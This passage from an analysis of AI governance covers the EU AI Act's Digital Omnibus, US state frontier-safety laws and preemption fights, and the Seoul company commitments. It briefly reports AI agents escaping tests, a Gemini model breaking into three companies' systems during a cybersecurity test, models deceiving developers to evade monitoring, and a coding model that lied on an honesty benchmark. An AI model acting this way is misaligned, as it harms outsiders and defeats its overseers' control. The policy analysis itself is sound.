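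The EU has resisted at least some of this pressure. It announced the Google fine after more than a year of such threats, and it has continued to question OpenAI and Anthropic. But it could still yield quietly, by delaying cases or imposing small fines. According to ZDFheute, an anonymous EU official told AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States does influence enforcement. This is only one remark, but the official had little reason to invent it, and it fits the gap between law and enforcement in the labour-rights data.

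American politics may also weaken the threat. After Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the EU renewed efforts to negotiate a global agreement on AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Voter surveys suggested that worries about AI and data centres had contributed to the defeat.

### What the Omnibus delayed

The most visible retreat from the Act is the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendments postponed the high-risk duties and left most of the rest of the Act in place, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, though people often describe them as a postponement of the whole Act.

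| Rules | Start date | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | No delay |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | No delay |
| Labels for chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
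| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 16 months' delay |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2028 | 12 months' delay |

The delay may be permanent for some systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that releases recruitment software for private employers in November 2027 might therefore never have to comply, while a competitor that releases the same product in January 2028 must comply immediately. This gives companies a reason to release systems before the duties begin.

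According to its preamble, the Omnibus delayed these duties because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their national authorities. A legislature's explanation is weak evidence of its motives, but both problems were real. A manufacturer cannot easily prove that a medical device meets the law before the detailed standard exists, or if its country has not yet set up the national authority.

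European governments had also worried for years about falling behind. In 2022 France proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models. Eighteen months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them and asking for self-regulation. In between, the French startup Mistral had raised €105 million. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the costs of the Act "could kill Mistral". The three governments took this position a year before Trump's re-election, so his threats cannot explain it. In the first half of 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI, which France had also begun to question before Trump's re-election. In the same period, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the Act.

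The choice of what to delay also points to causes within Europe. The Omnibus helped the many European companies that make or use high-risk systems. If American threats had been the main reason for it, it would probably have relaxed the model duties, which fall mainly on large American developers. The comparison is imperfect because there was less excuse to postpone the model duties, which were already in force and had a Code to explain them. American pressure probably made delay more attractive to governments that already wanted it. The evidence that this pressure changed the text of the law is weaker than the evidence that it affects enforcement.

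Europe also tightened some rules in the same package. The new ban on sexual images followed the Commission's investigation of X in January 2026, after manipulated images made with Grok appeared on the platform. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than twice the maximum fine for breaching the duties on catastrophic risk. Voters can see the victims of such images, whereas the harms that Article 55 is meant to prevent have mostly not happened yet.

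### Models that nobody is selling

The Act is mainly a law about products. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that pre-release tests and models used only for internal research therefore generally fall outside it. This made some sense when people thought a model was harmless until its release.

The incidents of 2026 showed that a model can attack strangers during a test. Google reported another case in September, saying that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The victims of such attacks need not be the developer's customers or even have heard of the model.

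Lawyers and officials disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the escapes show a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, since it covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. A developer can answer that the duty under Article 55 begins only when the model reaches the market. That defence would be weaker if the escaped model was already on sale, because the exemption covers only work before release.

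Even if the Commission wins this argument, its interpretation would do little to prevent the next escape. The AI Office could punish a developer afterwards, but it would have no clear right to inspect the test environment beforehand. The port inspectors, by contrast, could detain a ship before it sank. A developer might also use its most capable model only internally, speeding up its own research for months before any European duty applied.

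Market access could still provide some leverage. A company that wants to sell its next model in Europe has reason to satisfy the AI Office about its laboratory too, whether or not the law requires it. The Commission relies partly on this when it questions OpenAI and Anthropic about their changed practices. This leverage is weaker for a model that the developer doesn't plan to sell, and for a company that values being first in research more than its European revenue.

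Members of the European Parliament from four parties have asked for a liability law that would let people and companies harmed by AI claim compensation. Depending on its wording, such a law could cover a model's escape from a laboratory, because victims would have to show that the developer had caused damage, but not that it had put the model on sale. The Commission dropped the idea of such a law in 2025 and would have to revive it.

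## State AI safety laws in the United States and the attempts to override them

Since 2024, American states have been adding safety rules for the most powerful AI models, even though competition should lower standards most easily among states. A developer can move from California to Texas without arranging visas for its staff or losing American customers. But the strongest resistance to the rules has come from the federal government.

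### The bill that California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to write a safety protocol before training such a model, be able to shut it down, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, which came to at least $10 million for any model the bill covered.

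Wiener had already softened the bill in August 2024. Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for a group that supported the bill. Wiener dropped a planned regulator and the penalty for perjury, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Developers would pay civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that skipped its tests without causing either might pay nothing. Other changes made the bill stricter, including a duty to publish the safety protocol.

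Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules that depended on how people use a model. Michigan Public (2024) linked the veto to Silicon Valley's position in a global AI race, but Newsom's message mentions neither foreign competitors nor companies leaving. He does begin by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he evidently had the industry in mind.

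Governor Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, cannot fully explain his veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenues, but requires much less of those companies than SB 1047 would have.

### Whether developers would have left

In the summer of 2024, companies warned that SB 1047 would drive the industry out of California. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It also cited Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who thought companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians. The industry group Chamber of Progress predicted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would take their tax revenue with them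 and that other states would fill the void.

Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, pointed out that developers could not have avoided the bill by moving, because it applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. Incorporating in another state would not have helped either, since that affects only company law. A developer could have avoided the bill by withholding its models from California, but it would have lost its customers in the country's most populous state. Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, called the fear that developers would leave "contrived" and noted that OpenAI had also threatened to leave the EU.

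The closest thing to evidence of a developer leaving California is a claim by unnamed sources in The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* that OpenAI had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices, which is far short of leaving. No frontier developer is known to have left the state because of SB 53, but that law requires so little that few would have had a reason to. How developers would have responded to SB 1047 is still unknown.

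### What the later laws require

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves out internal use. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers.

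SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety for models. A developer can weaken its safety framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly.

To meet opponents' concerns, legislators dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also cut the maximum fine per violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the new threshold. The EU could fine the same company €15 million. Legislators broadened the law's definition of a catastrophe, however. An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required more than 100 people to be killed or seriously injured, and legislators lowered that number to 50.

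They also narrowed what counts as an incident, which matters because AI agents escaped in the summer of 2026. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. It must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law may therefore not require a developer to report an agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone. SB 1047 would have covered more of these cases, because it counted any action a model took without being asked, if the action demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

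New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsor, Bores, argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that the law can stop companies from cutting safety tests to keep up with their rivals. The Act covered companies that spent over $100 million training the most capable models. It would have required them to publish and follow a safety plan, disclose serious incidents, and hold back any model that their own tests showed to be unreasonably dangerous.

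Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. They dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
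| **Main duties apply to** | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| **Ban on releasing a dangerous model** | Yes | No | No |
| **Yearly independent audit** | Yes | No | No |
| **Normal deadline for reporting an incident** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine, first violation** | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $1 million |

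New York thus adopted much of California's weaker standard without any developer having to relocate. This resembles Smuha's warning that common rules can be weak. But California's law also gave other states a model to copy, and some legislators have since tried to add to it. Illinois's SB 315, for example, includes the independent audits that California dropped.

Two other California bills concern outside checks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813 would have state-approved private bodies verify that developers take proper precautions. Its original version also gave developers who passed this check a defence against some injury lawsuits. Such a defence is a reward for complying, the *r* in Baron and Diermeier's condition, and a state can offer such a reward more easily than campaigners can.

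### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws by passing a federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Republican lawmakers circulated similar language that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but Congress did not pass it.

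President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that a president has no power to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws.

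None of these steps struck down a state law, but two states retreated while the steps were under way. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia had proposed a bill with the same thresholds as SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the chamber's leader that it was "categorically opposed". Fiefia later defeated a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so Republican voters in his district did not punish him for defying the White House. He plans to bring the bill back.

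Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, mainly to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change he already wanted.

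Congress moved towards a law that would replace state rules with federal ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of state laws on frontier models.

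The federal bill would also have raised some standards. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it included independent audits, which neither California nor New York had managed to keep. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with any federal safety rules.

### After the November 2026 elections

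Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice.

On 19 November Trahan published a plan to turn the FRONTIER Act's limit on state laws into a floor. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one, and the Act would override only weaker laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by early December. A floor would solve the problem in the two-jurisdiction game, because no state could attract developers by going below it. But courts would have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports within a day but no audits, while the federal law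 required audits but allowed two weeks for reports.

Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, says the industry wants a single standard that companies can follow in all fifty states. A federal minimum that states could exceed would not guarantee that. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that conflicting rules burden smaller businesses most and might lead some to withdraw from a state. This is a fair objection to many state AI laws, but it has less force against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only to very large companies.

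The Democrats' new majorities fall short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override Trump's veto. Congress therefore looks unlikely to abolish state safety laws soon, but it may not pass minimum federal safety standards either. In the meantime, the Justice Department's task force can continue to sue.

Even defenders of state authority would let the federal government take over part of AI regulation. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports a joint position in which the country's governors seek to keep their power to protect consumers, workers and children, but would leave risks of national or international scope to the federal government. Fiefia also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. State laws on catastrophic risk may therefore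 be among the easiest for Congress to bargain away.

### Competition with China as the reason

People who want to limit state laws often say that those laws could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. OpenAI wrote in its letter against SB 1047 that a clear federal framework would help the country keep "its competitive advantage against countries like China". Abiri records that OpenAI warned the government in 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of the ten-year moratorium argued that the United States would lose an AI arms race without it. Obernolte said his bill would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI".

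The argument for overriding state laws is strongest when those laws delay the best models. The United States could then lose a race with China because of fifty separate sets of tests and approvals, even if each state's rules were sensible. CCIA's economist counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. He estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the result depends heavily on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

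Opponents reply that the frontier laws cause little delay. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that SB 1047 mostly required what companies had already promised to do. Bores points to New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies, which took effect in 2017 without driving Wall Street away. That comparison addresses the threat to relocate better than the fear of falling behind China, since a rule can slow a company that stays. However, SB 53 and the final RAISE Act mostly require developers to publish and report information rather than wait.

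Competition with China is also not a reason to prefer federal rules to state ones, because a federal audit takes as long as a state one. In 2024 OpenAI cited this competition when it asked for federal regulation in place of state regulation. A year later, others cited it to defend a moratorium with no federal safety rules. Some companies may use the argument because it is more persuasive than objecting to their own costs. It has still influenced officials who could sue states and withhold money from them.

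The pressure to undo or block state AI safety laws came mainly from the federal government, which wanted to stay ahead of another country. Rivalry between the states had less effect. Developers' threats to relocate may have helped defeat SB 1047, and may also have deterred less ambitious states from proposing laws, which would be hard to detect. But no state is known to have repealed a frontier safety law to attract a developer from another state. California and New York had no such laws before 2025 and now have modest ones, although legislators weakened both along the way.

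### Who applied the pressure

The groups that sponsored SB 53 were all American: the Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, which began as a youth movement. Unions, AI safety organisations and Anthropic supported it. State officials of both parties fought preemption, and child-safety groups campaigned against the 2025 moratorium. The FRONTIER Act exempts state laws that protect minors, which suggests that its sponsors did not want a fight over child safety.

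Companies and their founders spent heavily on the elections. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First, a group partly backed by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favoured stricter rules. Ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won, including Wiener. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million to support light federal regulation, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of those 41 had safe seats, so the success rates are weak evidence of which side persuaded more voters. In June, Leading the Future had helped defeat Bores in a congressional primary, spending $8 million against him while Public First spent $15 million for him.

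Very little of this pressure came from abroad, and what did was mostly indirect. American law bars foreign nationals from spending money on elections, the most expensive channel of influence. Foreign governments could not have supplied the 99 votes in the Senate, but they had helped to produce the promises that companies made at an international summit in Seoul. Saunders and Kokotajlo could cite those promises, and state legislators then turned them into law. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they take account of international standards.

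### Britain's unwritten bill

In Britain, by contrast, the new government said in July 2024 that it would place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. It has not published a bill, so there has been no draft for companies to weaken or law for the US government to challenge.

California already has most of the leading American developers, with their staff and investors, while Britain is still trying to attract more of them, so Britain has more to fear from a developer's threat to invest elsewhere. Britain must also protect its trade with the United States, which could respond to a British law with tariffs. California has its own disputes with Washington, but Washington cannot put tariffs on California's exports to other states.

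## The Seoul safety commitments: public promises that companies could revise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose severe risks they could not reduce. This was quicker than passing a law on powerful AI models, which Britain's next government promised to do two months later. Most of the companies were based outside both countries. Because the promises were public, breaking them could damage a company's reputation, but it carried no legal penalty.

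### What the companies promised

The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to assess its most capable models for severe risks before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below the thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful.

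The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

The commitments left each company free to choose its own thresholds and to judge whether a model had crossed them. Companies' approaches "may evolve", provided they publish the changes and their reasons. Arguably, this lets a company change how it keeps the commitments but not abandon them. However, a government that thought a developer had broken its promise could only complain, because the commitments include no penalty and no equivalent of the arbitration that a union in Bangladesh could use against a clothing brand.

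British officials already had reason to doubt voluntary promises. At the 2023 summit, four leading developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access by late April 2024. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

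### How companies kept their promises to the White House

The American government had obtained similar promises in 2023, when fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on subjects such as safety testing, security and watermarking. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. The study scored companies only on what they had published themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

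The companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI scoring highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did worst at showing that they protected their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% on this, and eleven scored zero. By contrast, all sixteen had reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models.

A company that scored zero may have acted without disclosing it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. The scoring was generous in other places. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or image models that needed it. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of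 child sexual exploitation.

The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, early signatures may be a poor measure of a government's success, because the companies that sign first may be those with the least to change.

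### Who published a safety framework

Ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025. Two companies that signed later, Magic and NVIDIA, had also published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories without a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

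The most important promise in the Seoul text required companies to be willing to stop both developing and deploying a dangerous model. METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development, but only six included both. Amazon's and xAI's covered only deployment, and Cohere's covered neither.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure the documents rather than the companies' behaviour. But a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on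 every criterion would score 51%, so much of what each framework lacks is something a competitor has already promised.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework 16 months after the deadline.

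These grades reflect the views of one panel. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the panel's members have long warned about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. The panel also relied mainly on public information, so a company that discloses more can get a better grade without being safer.

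The Future of Life Institute says it wants to put reputational pressure on companies. There is little sign so far that this has raised standards. Of the eight companies it graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, four did worse the second time, three got the same grade and only Meta improved. The comparison is imperfect because the institute added two indicators and a new panel member. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions and that more than half of the companies had answered its survey. Answering a survey takes little effort, though, and xAI stopped answering it.

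### Google's late safety report

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and took more than a month to publish detailed results of its safety tests. In August, about 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises in an open letter organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

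The vague wording of the commitments helped Google. Signatories promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, and to explain how governments and other outsiders help assess the risks, but the commitments set no deadline for doing so. Google could therefore say it had reported, while the parliamentarians could object that a safety report is much less useful once the public has the model.

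Google also had little to fear from the letter. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British politicians have more influence over it than most foreign politicians do. But the signatories could not fine the company, the government had no bill for them to strengthen, and few customers choose a chatbot based on when its safety report was published.

Google's later conduct suggests that the letter had at most a small effect. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a February 2026 upgrade to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when performance improves materially. When the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about these evaluations, Google first said that the older model's evaluations applied,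 then added that it had done further tests and found the upgrade safe to launch.

A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model. If that is right, people used a new frontier model for a week before Google published anything about its safety, which is still an improvement on the earlier delay of more than a month.

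### xAI's framework

xAI met the February 2025 deadline only with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. The Midas Project (2025) named it that month, along with Meta and Mistral, among the majority of signatories that had not fully kept their promise. xAI published a more complete version in August, six months late.

Criticism may have contributed to this, but the EU's duties for general-purpose models also began that month, and xAI had accepted the safety chapter of the EU's code, which requires a framework. Mistral faced similar criticism and has not published a framework, although it may have given one to the EU's AI Office privately.

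xAI published its framework but did not follow it. According to Gallagher, the framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher responds that loss of control may be a greater risk with a coding model, since it acts on a computer instead of only answering questions. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

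Because xAI had published a numerical limit on dishonesty, outsiders could see that it had exceeded that limit. They could not have seen this if xAI had promised only to avoid "unacceptable" dishonesty. But being open to this kind of check gives a company that dislikes criticism a reason to write vaguer promises. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

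### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the strongest promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed it either to put specified safeguards in place when a model reached a dangerous capability or to pause, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it published a new version without that commitment. According to a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, in circumstances that depend partly on its rivals.

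Gallagher reports the reasons that two senior people at Anthropic gave. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said it created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

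Karnofsky's argument is the more interesting one. If a test result can stop a company from selling its best model, the people who interpret the test have a strong reason to find the model harmless. A weaker promise may therefore lead to more honest testing. But the same reasoning would count against any costly safety rule that a company applies to itself, and it is at least as good an argument for having someone outside the company run and interpret the tests.

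One of the institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Gallagher agrees with Anthropic that the old policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, but concludes that an independent body supervised by the government should write standards for every developer, as in American accounting. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training expect a return.

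Gallagher also criticises the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's SB 53, for defining levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The law therefore enforces Anthropic's vaguer promises, while the more detailed ones in the Responsible Scaling Policy remain voluntary.

Anthropic published and explained the change, as the Seoul text requires. The new policy is harder to reconcile with the company's promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot reduce, since that promise did not depend on what competitors did. The new policy has some strengths, including outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and the panel still judged it the most detailed of the nine companies' frameworks.

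Anthropic's reputation appears to have suffered little. A few months after it dropped the promise, the institute's index again ranked it first, with the same C+. The experts grade companies against fixed standards, and they did lower OpenAI's grade in the same edition. But the overall grade averages six subjects, only one of which is safety frameworks, so weakening a single promise need not change it. In the compliance condition, Anthropic had to weigh such criticism against the business it would lose if it paused and its competitors did not.

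### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI had added a similar condition in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic. Its framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause.

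There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a competitor has already released a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, a company that withholds an equally capable one loses business and may prevent very little harm. A company is also more likely to keep a promise it can afford. The Bangladesh Accord also had a condition: it would take effect only after four major buyers had signed. But once it was in force, a brand could not use a competitor's refusal to sign as a reason to stop paying for repairs.

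A clause like OpenAI's is easy to trigger when there are many competitors. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, within a year and 72% within three years. The developer may also trigger the clause by mistake, because it has to judge its rivals' safeguards from the outside.

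One careless company can then affect all the others. In a hypothetical group of five developers, the first keeps its safeguards only if every rival does. The second will tolerate one careless rival, the third two and the fourth three. All four would keep their safeguards if the fifth did, but the fifth has promised nothing and releases a model without them. The first developer then drops its safeguards, which makes two careless companies. That exceeds the second developer's limit, so it drops its safeguards too, followed by the third and then the fourth as their limits are exceeded.

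Outsiders could prevent this by pressing the fifth developer to adopt safeguards, or by persuading the first to tolerate a single careless rival so that the chain never starts. The first developer may be easier to influence because it has at least made a promise, whereas a developer like DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments and has no published framework.

Standards can also slip without any company breaking its own rules. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors already offer. The researchers warn that this could weaken standards collectively over time. If each new model were allowed to add 5% to the risk from existing models, ten releases could raise the total by 63%, even though each company could truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

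A condition can also allow companies to be more careful. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under verifiable terms. Anthropic's proposals of September 2026 also called for coordination. Stopping together would remove the fear of losing business to rivals. But the Future of Life Institute points out that neither company had defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, and that neither had committed to move first.

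### Whether careful companies pull the others up

Anthropic has long argued that a leading developer can start a "race to the top" by showing that a company can take precautions and still succeed, because customers and potential recruits will then expect its competitors to take precautions too. The dates when companies first published a safety framework are a rough test of this argument. Most of the dates below come from a copy of METR's list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*.

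| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI (first full version) | August 2025 | 23 |
| Mistral, Z.ai | None by June 2026 | At least 32 |

OpenAI's quick response fits the theory, although it may already have been working on a framework. The theory fits Meta and Microsoft less well, because they published their frameworks on 3 and 8 February 2025, just before the Seoul deadline of 10 February. Both had been able to copy Anthropic for 17 months, so the deadline explains when they published much better than Anthropic's example does. Their timing is the best evidence that the Seoul commitments changed what companies did.

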